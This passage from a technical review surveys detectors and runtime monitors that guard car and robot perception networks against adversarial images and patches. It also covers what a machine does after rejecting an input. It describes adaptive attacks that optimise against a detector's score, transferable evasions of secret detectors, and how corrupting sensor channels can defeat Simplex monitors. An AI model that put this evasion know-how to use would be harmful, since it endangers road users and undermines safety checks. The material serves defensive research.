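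4. It combines the N p-values into one number, M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ (ε pₖ^(ε−1)) dε, which becomes large only if many of the p-values are small.
5. It keeps a running sum over successive frames, Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ₋₁ − δ), and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds the threshold τ.

One tested setting used N = 5, δ = 6 and τ = 6. If all five p-values are 0.5, M is about 0.3 and its natural logarithm is −1.2, so the running sum stays at zero. If all five are 0.01, M is about 8,000, its logarithm is 9 and the sum grows by about 3 per frame. Three such frames in a row trigger an alarm, but after a single one, the next ordinary frame brings the sum back to zero.

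Cai and colleagues tested the detector in the driving simulator CARLA. A car taking 20 camera images a second approached a stationary car from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h and was supposed to stop one to three metres short of it. On unaltered test images, its distance estimates were off by an average of 0.40 metres. Starting at a random moment in each attacked run, the attacker slightly altered every image to push the estimate towards 100 metres. In one example, the attack began after 1.2 seconds, the estimate became almost 20 metres too long and the car crashed.

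For each of six settings, the researchers made 100 normal runs and 100 attacked ones and stopped a run as soon as the detector raised an alarm. The detector caught every attack and raised no false alarms. The average detection delay ranged from 1 to 9 frames, or at most 0.45 seconds.

The evidence on false alarms is limited. A normal run takes about seven seconds, so 100 runs cover only about 12 minutes of driving. With no false alarms in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% of runs. The training images also came from the same simulated situation, varied only in speed, distance and rain. Cai and colleagues add that their attack may not be physically possible, since it changes the image data directly.

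The p-values measure how unusual an image is for the distance the network estimated. A wrong estimate can therefore raise the score even if the scene is ordinary. Thick fog may also raise it, because the autoencoder has not learned to reconstruct foggy images.

### Collecting evidence over several inputs

A running sum like Sₜ, called CUSUM, trades detection speed against false alarms. With classical methods of this kind, the designer sets the average time between false alarms, and the worst-case delay in detecting an attack doesn't depend on how long the machine has been running. But if the machine runs long enough, a false alarm will occur.

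*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) studies a stricter requirement, under which the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. The detector collects its evidence in a number Mₜ and raises an alarm when Mₜ reaches 1/α. With α at 1%, that is 100. The paper proves that any detector that meets this requirement must become more cautious as time passes. For some changes that begin between time t and time 2t, the expected delay is at least of the order of

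ln(t/α) / KL(Q‖P)

P and Q are the distributions of the data before and after the change, and KL is the same divergence that VisionGuard uses. At 20 frames a second and with α at 1%, the numerator is 15.8 after an hour and 18.1 after ten hours, so the delay grows slowly. The size of the change has a stronger effect, because the bound on the delay doubles if an attack produces half the divergence.

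This calculation treats P as the distribution of all harmless data. A car's data also changes suddenly when the car enters a tunnel, and the evidence would accumulate as it would during an attack.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole batch of inputs at once. It extracts activations for the batch and for a reference set of clean images, then compares how widely the activations spread in each set. It also adds random noise to each image and compares how much the activations scatter, because adversarial images tend to have less stable activations. It combines the two differences into one score.

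To find the threshold, the program mixes the batch with the reference set, splits the mixture at random and calculates the score again. It repeats this many times, then sets the threshold so that only 5% of the random splits score higher. A clean batch then has at most a 5% chance of rejection if it comes from the same distribution as the reference set.

On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of at most 4 on a scale of 255, the method rejected batches of ten adversarial images in every repetition, while an earlier method rejected 29.2% of them. When batches of 50 mixed adversarial and clean images, the method rejected 90.0% of those with 20 adversarial images and 35.0% of those with ten. It also rejected 3.8% of entirely clean batches. A patch that stays in view appears in every frame, whereas an attack on scattered frames would produce mixed batches, which are harder to detect.

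Zhou and colleagues state that the test checks for "distributional equality rather than adversariality", so a harmless change can also cause a rejection. This is a serious problem for a moving camera. Ten frames from the lane-keeping car cover half a second and show almost the same stretch of road. They would differ from a reference set collected on many roads even if nobody had tampered with them, so the 5% limit would no longer hold.

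### A second network that checks the label

In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, presented a detector that leaves the classifier unchanged and trains another network, the verifier, to judge its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, the program builds difficult examples by changing an image x with the true label y into an image u that the classifier gives a false label r. It looks for the u that minimises

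ℓ(f(u), r) − ℓ(g(u), y) + 0.05 G(u, r)

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy penalty, f is the classifier and g is the verifier. The first term moves the classifier towards the false label, and the minus sign before the second makes the program search for images that the verifier also gets wrong. G is small if the image's activations resemble those of genuine members of class r. The program calculates G by comparing up to 256 activations per class with a stored pattern, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far call a signature.

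The verifier then learns to recover the true label from these images. It also trains on ordinary images, where a further term keeps its probabilities close to the classifier's. The machine in use needs neither the signatures nor the activations. It runs both networks once and calculates the anomaly score

A(x) = 1 − π(ŷ | x)

where ŷ is the classifier's label and π(ŷ | x) is the probability that the verifier gives to that label. If the classifier's label is "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.30, A is 0.70.

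Each label c has its own threshold τ_c, the 95th percentile of A on clean calibration images that the classifier labels c. If there are fewer than 20 such images, the program uses a common threshold for all labels. The gate rejects an image if A(x) ≥ τ_ŷ. With a threshold of 0.60 for "truck" and 0.80 for "cat", the gate rejects an image that scores 0.70 if the classifier labels it "truck", but not if it labels it "cat". Separate thresholds prevent most of the false alarms from occurring on labels that are difficult for the verifier.

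The table gives averages from three training runs on untouched images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes.

| Test images | Classifier accuracy | Verifier accuracy | False alarm rate | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 85.7% | 5.55% | 0.36 ms |
| SVHN | 96.1% | 93.2% | 5.13% | 0.38 ms |
| STL-10 | 73.4% | 68.3% | 5.32% | 1.41 ms |

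The false alarm rate is near 5% because the designers set the threshold at the 95th percentile. The rate holds for new images of the same kind, but this doesn't show that the detector is good. At 20 frames a second, a 5% rate means the detector wrongly rejects one frame a second on average. The times are very short partly because the images are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, while an image from a car camera may have a million or more.

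The verifier is less accurate than the classifier on ordinary images, so it would be a poor replacement. The score measures how strongly the verifier supports the classifier's label, and ordinary mistakes can affect it as well as attacks. But at these thresholds the gate misses most ordinary mistakes. On STL-10, the classifier mislabelled 26.6% of the untouched images, while the gate rejected only 5.3% of all untouched images. Even if every rejected image was mislabelled, four out of five mistakes got through. The gate could also miss errors on unusual objects if both networks misclassify them in the same way, which is plausible because one began as a copy of the other. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report attack results only for attackers who know the verifier, and in most of those tests it missed more than half of the attacks.

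### Scores for robots and end-to-end driving

Several of these methods need label probabilities, which many newer control systems don't produce. An end-to-end driving network, for example, turns sensor data into driving decisions without producing a separate list of objects. *AD²* (2026) presents a detector for such networks that relies on consistency across space and time instead of object boxes or classification scores.

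Some robot models write down a plan before they move, so a detector can check whether the action fits the plan. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested this check against attacks on the written text and on the camera image. The check had an AUC of 0.996 when the attacker swapped object names in the text, but only 0.551 to 0.692 when the attacker applied the fast method to the image at five strengths. At a 10% false alarm rate, it detected between 19% and 38% of those image attacks. This is probably because an altered image can cause the same error in the plan and the action, so the two still match.

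The robot's joint sensors offer a more independent comparison because they measure the arm's position without using the camera, so an adversarial patch cannot change their readings. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, found that patches that work across many tasks distort how a vision-language-action model perceives the robot itself. Some produce features of a second, phantom robot, and others suppress the features of the real one.

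The detector uses those readings and the known shape of the arm to calculate where the arm should appear in the camera image. The model's vision network divides the image into small squares and computes a list of features zₖ for each square k. The detector scores how much each square resembles the robot:

Rₖ = D_B(zₖ) − D_R(zₖ)

D_R is the distance of the features from typical robot features, and D_B is their distance from typical background features. Both take account of how much such features normally vary in clean images. The detector then turns the values of Rₖ into weights πₖ that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the squares that look most like the robot. The final score is

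D_PV = √( Σₖ πₖ dₖ² )

where dₖ is the distance in the image from square k to the nearest square where the arm should be. If all the weight lies on the real arm, the score is zero. If a patch 100 pixels away attracts 10% of the weight, the score is √(0.1 × 100²), or about 32 pixels.

Wang, Xu and Li built patches using one family of simulated tasks and tested them on that family and three others. Seven patch designs from earlier research each reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 10% or less in all four families. The researchers report that their score detects such patches accurately and outperforms the image-only detectors in their comparison. The score needs no adversarial examples or further training of the model, only clean images, a calibrated camera and a model of the arm's shape.

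This score measures how much two sources of information about the arm contradict each other, so an unusual object on the table won't necessarily raise it, and an attack that changes only how the model represents the bottle or the pot might not either. One of the researchers' attacks was a picture of an additional robot arm, and a factory where two identical arms work side by side could give the detector much the same image every day.

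## Attackers who know the detector, and what independent sensors add

Most of the detection rates in the previous section come from attacks that targeted only the perception network. An adaptive attacker can also use the detector's score when computing the adversarial input.

### Attacking both networks at once

To attack a classifier, a program calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would make the correct label less likely, then changes the pixel's brightness slightly in that direction. If the detector is also a neural network, the same calculation works on its score. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph gives the attacker 3,072 values to adjust, which is usually enough to fool both the classifier and the detector, since the detector adds only one more number to keep low.

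Metzen and colleagues designed such an attack on their own detector, the small network that reads a classifier's inner activations. The attack looks for an image x that maximises

(1 − σ) J_cls(x, y) + σ J_det(x, 1)

J_cls is the classifier's penalty when the true label is y, and J_det is the detector's penalty when the right answer is "adversarial". The number σ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two goals. In each step, a pixel changes by

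0.25 × [(1 − σ) s_cls + σ s_det]

where s_cls is +1 if brightening the pixel raises the classifier's penalty and −1 if it lowers it, and s_det is the same for the detector. With σ at 0.3, a pixel moves by 0.25 brightness levels if the two signs agree. If they disagree, it moves by only 0.1, in the direction that misleads the classifier. Most of the change therefore goes into pixels that serve both purposes.

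The attack changed each pixel by at most 1 out of 255. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, it cut the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 30% and the detector's accuracy to about chance.

Metzen and colleagues then trained the detector against this attack. For each batch of training images, they generated new adversarial examples against the current detector, altering each image with probability one half and choosing σ at random. The hardened detector was more than 70% accurate at every σ tested. That is a clear improvement, but a detector that is 70% accurate on both harmless and adversarial images would still reject six harmless frames a second in the lane-keeping car. The test also used the same type of attack as the training.

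A manufacturer could try to keep the detector secret. Metzen and colleagues point out that a detector's output, unlike a classifier's, normally stays inside the system. A gate on a moving machine partly reveals that output, because anyone watching can see, for example, a car slow down after a rejection.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the one by Metzen and colleagues. They considered three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knows how its designers trained it but does not have the trained network, and one who knows everything. The fully informed attacker could evade all ten. Five made the classifier no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

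Six of the ten were much weaker than their designers had believed even when the attacker was unaware of them. The designers had tested them on weak attacks, while Carlini and Wagner used a stronger one that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term keeps the altered image x′ close to the original x. The penalty ℓ falls as the false label overtakes the others, and the program searches for the value of c that gives the smallest successful change. Metzen's detector detected simple attacks 99% of the time. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train detected this attack 81% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 28%.

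To test an attacker who knows the detector, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra label, "adversarial", which the function returns whenever the detector would reject the image. They then ran the usual attack on this function with an ordinary label as the target. Any image that the function gives the target label has fooled the classifier and passed the detector. Against Metzen's detector, the average change to an image had to be 34% larger than with no detector, but people still could not tell the altered images from the originals. Carlini and Wagner had trained this detector in the ordinary way, so the result does not cover the hardened version.

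Keeping the detector secret gave little protection in a test on handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors of this type on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. The resulting images also fooled the other detector 84% of the time, or 98% with changes that were 28% larger. The attacker had access to the classifier but not to the second detector.

One of the ten detectors had seemed to reveal that adversarial images in general differ from ordinary ones in certain statistical components. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the black borders of the handwritten-digit images. Border pixels in the original images are almost always exactly zero, and attacks tend to brighten them slightly. An attacker can remove the difference by leaving the border unchanged, and it did not appear in the CIFAR-10 photographs.

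Another detector ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and rejected images whose labels changed between runs. It still caught 60% of the images from the first adaptive attack on it. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's weakness to the formula it optimised, and changed the formula. A designer who had stopped after the first attack would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

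### What a robust detector would imply

Rejecting a manipulated image sounds much easier than labelling it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. In his definition, a detector and its classifier are robust on an image x up to a distance ε if they accept x and label it correctly, and if they either reject or correctly label every altered version within ε. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2:

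1. Run the detector on the incoming image x̂. If it accepts the image, output the label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that image.

To prove this, suppose an attacker has moved the original image x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search in step 2 must succeed, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image x′ that the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, so it is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. At that distance the detector accepts only correctly labelled images, so the label of x′ is correct.

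Suppose someone claims that a new detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255. This would imply a classifier with 90% accuracy for changes of up to 4. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier reached about 79% under those conditions without extra training data, so the implied claim about the classifier would be much more surprising than the claim about the detector.

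However, the implied classifier is impractical because step 2 requires searching a vast number of images with no efficient method for finding the right one. A robust detector could therefore exist without a practical robust classifier. The argument depends on whether unlimited computing time would make robust classification easier. Tramèr doubts it, because the evidence suggests that a shortage of training data is the main obstacle, and his construction needs no additional data. But he does not prove this, so the theorem is a test of plausibility and does not rule out good detectors.

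Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10, while the best classifier reached only 30% against changes half as large. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Results for methods with mathematical guarantees agreed much better with the theorem. A certified detector reached 37% robust accuracy for changes of up to 8, and a certified classifier reached 39% for changes of up to 4.

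Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust up to ε. Being able to reject an image therefore roughly doubles the change a gate can withstand.

The proof does not cover patches. If the attacker's patch is in the left corner of the image and the search in step 2 changes a patch-sized area in the right corner, the result differs from the original in two places, and a guarantee against one patch does not cover two.

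### The state of adaptive testing in 2026

To test their verifier, Vashagh and Razavi-Far collected 1,000 adversarial images for each attack and training run, all of which made the classifier give a chosen false label. They then counted how many the verifier accepted at thresholds that gave a false alarm rate of about 5%.

Three of the attacks, including the type used in training, could change each pixel by up to 8 on the scale of 255. The fourth, an L2 attack, limited only the square root of the sum of all squared changes, which allows larger changes to a few pixels. The last column of the table gives the results for four simpler detectors, each attacked directly through its own score.

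| Test images | Passed: attack used in training | Passed: two other attacks with the same pixel limit | Passed: L2 attack | Passed: four simpler detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 57.1% and 57.5% | 95.6% | 98.0% to 100% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 56.0% and 56.8% | 94.5% | 97.0% to 98.6% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 51.2% and 51.3% | 37.6% | 99.7% to 100% |

The simpler detectors used the classifier's confidence, a related "energy" score, the distance of the activations from normal values, or a small model trained on activations. On CIFAR-10, their AUC under attack was between 0.6% and 3.0%. An AUC this far below 50% means that the detectors almost always scored adversarial images as more normal than genuine ones.

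Training against adaptive attacks accounts for nearly all of the verifier's advantage. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, 53.8% of the attacks passed the full verifier and 99.8% passed a version without this training. The training protects mainly against the type of change used in the training attacks, as the L2 results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN show. It is unclear why the verifier did better against the L2 attack on STL-10. A stricter limit on false alarms also greatly reduces detection. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the verifier detected only 21.5% of the CIFAR-10 attacks of the type it was trained on.

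An attacker with copies of both networks can test each image in advance and discard any that the gate would reject, so failed attempts may be only a small setback. A moving car makes this harder because each frame needs a new calculation, and the attack used in training took 80 steps per image in these tests.

When a detector tests a whole batch of images, the attacker must also make the batch look normal as a group. Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that an early batch test could not detect attacks even in a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Zhou, Tian and colleagues report that their much more sensitive batch test, USAD, stays robust against an adaptive attack.

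### Certified patch detection

A detector that catches every attack in a test may still miss the next one. For patches up to a set size, researchers can prove that a defense works instead of relying on tests. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. With certified recovery, the system gives the correct label despite the patch. Certified detection is weaker because it guarantees only a warning if the label is wrong, and the system has to use its fallback often.

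*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a certified detection method called HiCert. Like earlier methods, it blanks out a square of the image, runs the classifier on the masked copy, and repeats this with the square in other positions. The set of positions ensures that at least one square completely covers any patch of the permitted size, wherever it is.

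The older rule rejects an image if any masked copy gets a different label from the full image. Suppose a camera sees a 50 km/h sign and the classifier labels every masked copy "50". An attacker then adds a patch that changes the label of the full image to "100". In one of the masked copies, the blank square hides the whole patch, so that copy is the same as it would have been without the attack and is still labelled "50". The labels differ, so the gate rejects the image. Knowing how the detector works doesn't help the attacker, because nothing under the blank square can affect that copy's label.

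The proof works only if the classifier labels every masked copy of the clean image correctly. Suppose one square hides the digit 5 and the classifier labels that copy "100". The attacker can then put the patch there and may get the full image and all the copies to agree on "100".

HiCert closes part of this gap by also checking the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its label. It rejects an image if any masked copy has a different label from the image, or has the same label with a confidence below a threshold τ. Suppose the copy without the 5 gets the label "100" with a confidence of 0.6, and τ is 0.8. The attacker cannot change that copy, because the square hides the patch. Even if the image and all its masked copies are labelled "100", HiCert rejects the image because 0.6 is below τ. HiCert can therefore certify a clean image if every wrongly labelled masked copy has a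 confidence below τ.

The table shows the results on ImageNet for square patches covering 2% of the image. The classifier labelled 82.5% of the clean images correctly.

| Rule | Correctly labelled and certified (share of all images) | False alarm rate on correctly labelled clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only (older rule) | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.7 | 81.2% | 37.6% |
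| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% |

At τ = 0.8, the guarantee covers nearly every image that the classifier gets right, but the gate also rejects almost half of those images even without an attack. Some of the additional rejections are useful, because HiCert rejected 93.9% of the clean images that the classifier mislabelled, compared with 62.1% under the older rule. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the certified share rose from 74.3% to 91.7%.

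The missing certificates matter in practice. Zhou, Wei and colleagues built actual patches for ImageNet and could defeat the older rule on almost every image it had failed to certify.

Engineers issue the certificates before deployment, on test images with known labels. On the road, the system cannot check whether the clean version of the current image would have been certified, so the figures describe how often the guarantee should hold on similar images. The guarantee also covers only a single patch up to the set size. A poster that fills 2% of the camera image at 20 metres fills about 8% at 10 metres, so it can exceed that size as the car approaches. This is less of a problem for a sticker on a traffic sign if the system first crops the image to the sign, because the sticker's share of the cropped image stays about the same. The proof also applies to one label per image and does not carry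 over directly to a lane position or a robot's movement.

Certified recovery would avoid many of these rejections, but it is harder to achieve. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied an existing recovery method, PatchCleanser, to GTSRB with patches covering 2.4% of the image. PatchCleanser masks the image at 36 positions, singly and in pairs, and certifies it if the classifier is right for all 666 combinations. With ordinary training, it certified only 1.7% of images with a small classifier and 4.8% with a larger one.

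The main reason was the design of the signs, because a mask over the centre can hide the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80. A single mask in one of the four central positions raised the small classifier's error rate to between 50% and 59%, and none of the 651 speed-limit images was certified. Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on masked signs, which raised the certified share to 53.5% and 60.0%. They tested only digital patches, on 2,000 images. HiCert's 91.7% on the same collection comes from a different classifier and a slightly smaller patch, so the results are only roughly comparable.

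### When the attacker controls the sensor channels

All of these detectors read the same camera image as the perception network. A system with several sensors can also compare their readings, but this helps only if the attacker cannot corrupt too many of the sensors. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (October 2026), Yasser Al-Eryani proves how many corrupted sensors a Simplex monitor can tolerate. Such a monitor switches from the main controller to a fallback when the machine's state becomes dangerous.

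The theorem describes the sensor readings at time k as

yₖ = C xₖ + aₖ

Here xₖ is the true state, such as distance and speed, and the matrix C determines how each sensor, or channel, responds to it. The attacker adds aₖ, which can have any value on up to q channels and is zero on the others. The system is *k-sparse observable* if the readings over time still determine the state completely after any k channels are removed.

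By the theorem, the monitor can guarantee safety against every attack on q channels if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. The theorem assumes that the measurements have no noise, that the monitor reacts without delay, and that a compromised controller can steer the machine into the states that the attack hides. It also assumes that the monitor may interrupt the main controller only after the state has left a permitted region called the trigger set.

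An example shows where the factor of two comes from. A car is 40 metres from an obstacle, and the monitor should start braking when an obstacle is within 45 metres. A patch makes the camera system output a distance of 80 metres.

- With a camera, a laser scanner and a radar that each measure the distance directly, the readings are 80, 40 and 40. If at most one channel is corrupt, the distance must be 40 metres, because a true distance of 80 would mean that two channels were wrong. The car brakes.
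- With only the camera and the scanner, the readings are 80 and 40. Either the camera is wrong and the obstacle is close, or the scanner is wrong and the obstacle is far away. Both explanations need one corrupt channel, and no calculation on these two numbers can decide between them.

In the theorem's terms, q is 1, so the distance must remain measurable after any two channels are removed. Three direct sensors leave one, which is enough, but two sensors leave none. The car would need five direct sensors to tolerate two corrupt channels.

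In the two-sensor case, the attacker does not have to imitate a harmless situation perfectly, only to corrupt one channel so that the disagreement between the sensors could equally well come from an attack on the other. No detector that reads only these two channels can solve this problem, whatever its training or computing power.

Using several devices can give a false sense of security. Three cameras that look at the same patch and run the same perception network may all output 80 metres, in which case the attacker controls all three channels with one printed patch. Digital signatures do not help either, because they show only that the data came from the camera unaltered, which is also true of an image that contains the patch.

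A sensor that the attacker cannot influence is much more useful than another vulnerable one. Al-Eryani proves that if the trusted channels determine the state by themselves, it can be recovered even when every other channel is corrupt. For the car, one reliable distance sensor out of the attacker's reach would meet this condition for obstacles ahead, however many cameras the patch fools. The monitor needs only the part of the state that matters for safety. It must detect that something is 40 metres ahead, but it doesn't have to distinguish a lorry from a van.

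The theorem's test case is the control of mobile phone networks, where phones supply many of the measurements and an attacker can own some of the phones. In a simulated ring of six radio cells, with six phone-based channels and two trusted counters inside the base stations, the system tolerated one corrupt channel. With three trusted counters, it tolerated corruption of all six phone-based channels. The result applies to cars only by analogy, because the simulations used a simplified linear model and no cameras. The attack requires precise knowledge of the system. When the attacker's model was off by 1%, the attack left detectable traces in 92% of the trials.

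### Why fixed error rates are not enough

Al-Eryani cites a 2026 method by S. Kaczmarek for monitors with random errors. It uses a monitor's measured miss rate, false alarm rate and range of detection delays to calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure over a given period.

If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of missing each dangerous situation and a machine meets ten of them in a year, the probability of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. An attacker who can find the conditions that cause the misses can create them on purpose, and the monitor may then miss every time. The verifier's miss rate also depended on the attack. On CIFAR-10 it was 57% for one type and 96% for another, so no single rate can be used in the formula.

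### Acting on the worst possible state

If the sensors do not meet the theorem's condition, the monitor can still protect the machine by giving up some availability, the time during which the main controller can run. Al-Eryani's *set-valued monitor* keeps every state consistent with the readings, assuming at most q channels are corrupt, and switches to the fallback if any of those states lies outside the trigger set. With readings of 80 and 40 metres, it brakes because the true distance could be 40 metres.

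GUARDIAN also acts on the worst possible state, but only for small changes to the measurements. The set-valued monitor allows for changes of any size on a few channels, which is closer to the effect of a patch that misleads the camera but does not alter the radar signal.

Al-Eryani compared several monitors in the radio simulation, where the safe load limit was 1. One monitor chose a single state from the possible ones, and the attacker could influence the choice. It never switched to the fallback, and the load reached 52.9. The set-valued monitor switched at step 13 and kept the load below 0.59. A more cautious monitor switched at step 5, as soon as the possible states disagreed.

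Real sensors also disagree slightly without an attack, which widens the set of possible states. If v̄ is the limit on the total noise during the observation period, the width of that set is at most

D = 2v̄ / γ

where γ measures how clearly the channels still register a change in the safety-relevant state after the removal of the worst 2q. Suppose the main controller may run up to a load of 0.20 and the monitor switches at 0.30. Unnecessary switching is impossible only if D is at most 0.10. In the simulated network, γ was 0.913, so a noise limit of 0.03 gave a width of 0.07, which fits. A limit of 0.1 gave 0.22, and the monitor could then interrupt a controller that was working normally.

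As long as the noise stays within its limit and the attacker controls no more than q channels, the set-valued monitor never classifies a dangerous state as safe. But an attacker can still cause an interruption by pushing the state to the edge of the trigger set, and the result then depends on how safe the fallback is.

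## What the machine does after a rejection

A moving machine still needs a command for the next fraction of a second after the gate rejects an image. The gate can block the command and hand the machine to a fallback. It can discard the suspect image and continue on the last trusted value or a prediction. Or it can flag the command, letting it through with a warning to a person, a planning program or a log. The lane-keeping car travels at 25 metres per second and takes 20 pictures a second, so it moves 1.25 metres between pictures while any of these responses takes effect.

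### Blocking

When the gate blocks, the actuators receive only the fallback's commands. Suppose the fallback brakes moderately, at a = 3 m/s². From a speed of v = 25 m/s, the car stops after

v / a ≈ 8.3 seconds and v² / 2a ≈ 104 metres

Over that distance, the fallback usually has to steer as well. If the road begins to bend just as the gate blocks and the car goes straight on, its sideways distance from the lane centre after s metres is about

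s² / 2R

where R is the radius of the bend. With R at 500 metres, a gentle curve, the car comes to rest about 11 metres to the side of its lane. To stop inside the lane, the fallback needs lane information that the attacker has not corrupted. This could come from a different kind of sensor, an accurate map or the lane shape stored from earlier images. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) sets minimum requirements for a "straight stop" and an "in-lane stop", which it treats as separate types.

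Traffic behind the car is another danger. If another car follows 25 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, that driver must brake at about 4.8 m/s² to avoid a collision. If the fallback were instead emergency braking at 8 m/s², the gap would close by the time the driver behind began to brake. Ferreira and colleagues also warn that emergency braking, a common default for systems that depend on cameras, may be unsafe on a highway.

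### Discarding

When the gate discards an image, the actuator still receives a normal command, but the controller calculates it from old information. After ten discarded frames, the car has travelled 12.5 metres on such commands. This hardly matters on a straight road. The table shows what happens if the 500-metre bend begins at the first discarded frame and the car keeps its wheels straight.

| Frames discarded | Time | Distance travelled | Sideways drift | Angle between car and lane |
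|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 1.25 m | 0.002 m | 0.1° |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 12.5 m | 0.16 m | 1.4° |
| 23 | 1.15 s | 28.75 m | 0.83 m | 3.3° |
| 40 | 2 s | 50 m | 2.5 m | 5.7° |

The car has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it reaches the line after 23 or 24 frames. After ten frames it is only 16 centimetres off centre, but it is moving away from the centre at 0.6 metres per second, so it has to correct both its position and its angle when the next good image arrives.

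Discarding a rejected input can do more harm than the attack. A lane estimate that is off by one degree moves the car 0.87 metres sideways in two seconds, while driving straight on in this bend moves it almost three times as far.

Prediction works considerably better, because the last good image usually shows the road well ahead, including the start of the bend. The system can store that lane shape and use wheel and rotation sensors to calculate how far the car has moved along it. Small errors in this calculation add up, and the stored image does not show a vehicle that has since pulled into the lane, so the designer needs to set a time limit, perhaps half a second, after which the gate blocks.

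The last value may also be compromised. The autoencoder detector of Cai and colleagues took between one and nine frames on average to raise an alarm. If the alarm comes on the ninth frame of an attack, the previous eight are suspect, and a system that holds the most recent value would hold the attacker's. The system has to use a value from before the attack began, which is almost half a second older.

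Discarding rejected frames works best against an attack that affects scattered frames. A patch visible to the camera from 50 metres away stays in view for two seconds, much longer than a half-second limit.

### Flagging

When the gate flags an image, the suspect command still reaches the actuator unchanged. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to notice the warning, understand it and take the wheel, the car travels 62.5 metres under that command. If the detected lane is off by one degree, the car drifts 1.09 metres and crosses the line before the driver acts. The reaction time is an assumption, and a driver who is reading would probably need longer.

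Flagging is safer when the decision can wait. *Defending Machine Learning Systems from Adversarial Attacks* (Kruthiveti Subrahmanyeswara Sai, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), a patent application from the car-electronics company Harman, describes an 80 mph speed-limit sign altered so that the network reads it as 30 mph. When the score reaches the threshold, the system can alert the user, ask the user to classify the sign, or look up the correct sign in an online map service. A car can keep its speed for a few seconds while it waits for the correct limit, but it can't wait that long to find out where its lane is.

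The warning can also go to the planning program, which can slow the car and leave a longer gap to the vehicle in front. At 15 m/s, the car travels 37.5 metres in the same 2.5 seconds, instead of 62.5. A warning that goes only to a log does not affect the current journey, but engineers can later label the stored images and use them to retrain the network.

Alerting a person after a rejection works only if that person is paying attention, can take control, and still takes the warnings seriously. People are less likely to take them seriously if most are false alarms.

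### Machines that are safe when still

Blocking is easiest for a machine that is harmless when it stops, such as a lock that stays shut after rejecting a face. People inside still need a way to open the door that does not depend on the camera, because the lock could otherwise trap them in a fire.

A factory arm can usually stop within a fraction of a second, and brakes in its joints can hold it in place. The main drawback is lost production. But stopping can cause harm, since the arm may be pressing on something or holding a part over a person's hands. For these cases, the designer needs to provide a short retreat movement that relies only on the joint sensors.

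A drone cannot safely switch off in the air, because it falls if its motors stop. To hover in one place, it needs a position estimate, which may come from the camera whose input the gate has just rejected. A car is stable when stationary, so it can brake safely in an empty car park, but if it stops in fast traffic, other vehicles may hit it.

### Caps, other sensors and coarser labels

A designer has several options between obeying a suspect command and stopping the machine. One is to cap the command, as in the safe mode of the Bosch patent. A cap does little against a slow drift, so it works better together with a lower speed.

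The gate can also switch to another controller. Ferreira and colleagues call this the most direct and most widely used response, but note that a simple controller is hard to build for a system that needs machine learning to determine its position. Many designs therefore hand control to a human driver, which is dangerous when a fast reaction is needed.

If a backup sensor is available, the system can switch to it and keep its normal controller. In the lane-keeping car, a laser scanner can replace the camera for measuring distances to other vehicles, but it may detect painted lines poorly.

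For some decisions, a less precise label is enough. If the network can't reliably tell a car from a truck, the system could report only "vehicle", which is all the controller needs to brake. Ferreira and colleagues suggest this as an extension of existing work. They also describe a method that, after detecting an adversarial example, rules out the network's label and tries to recover the original one. Such methods depend on the detector being right, because on a harmless image they would replace a correct label with a wrong one.

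### Repairing the image

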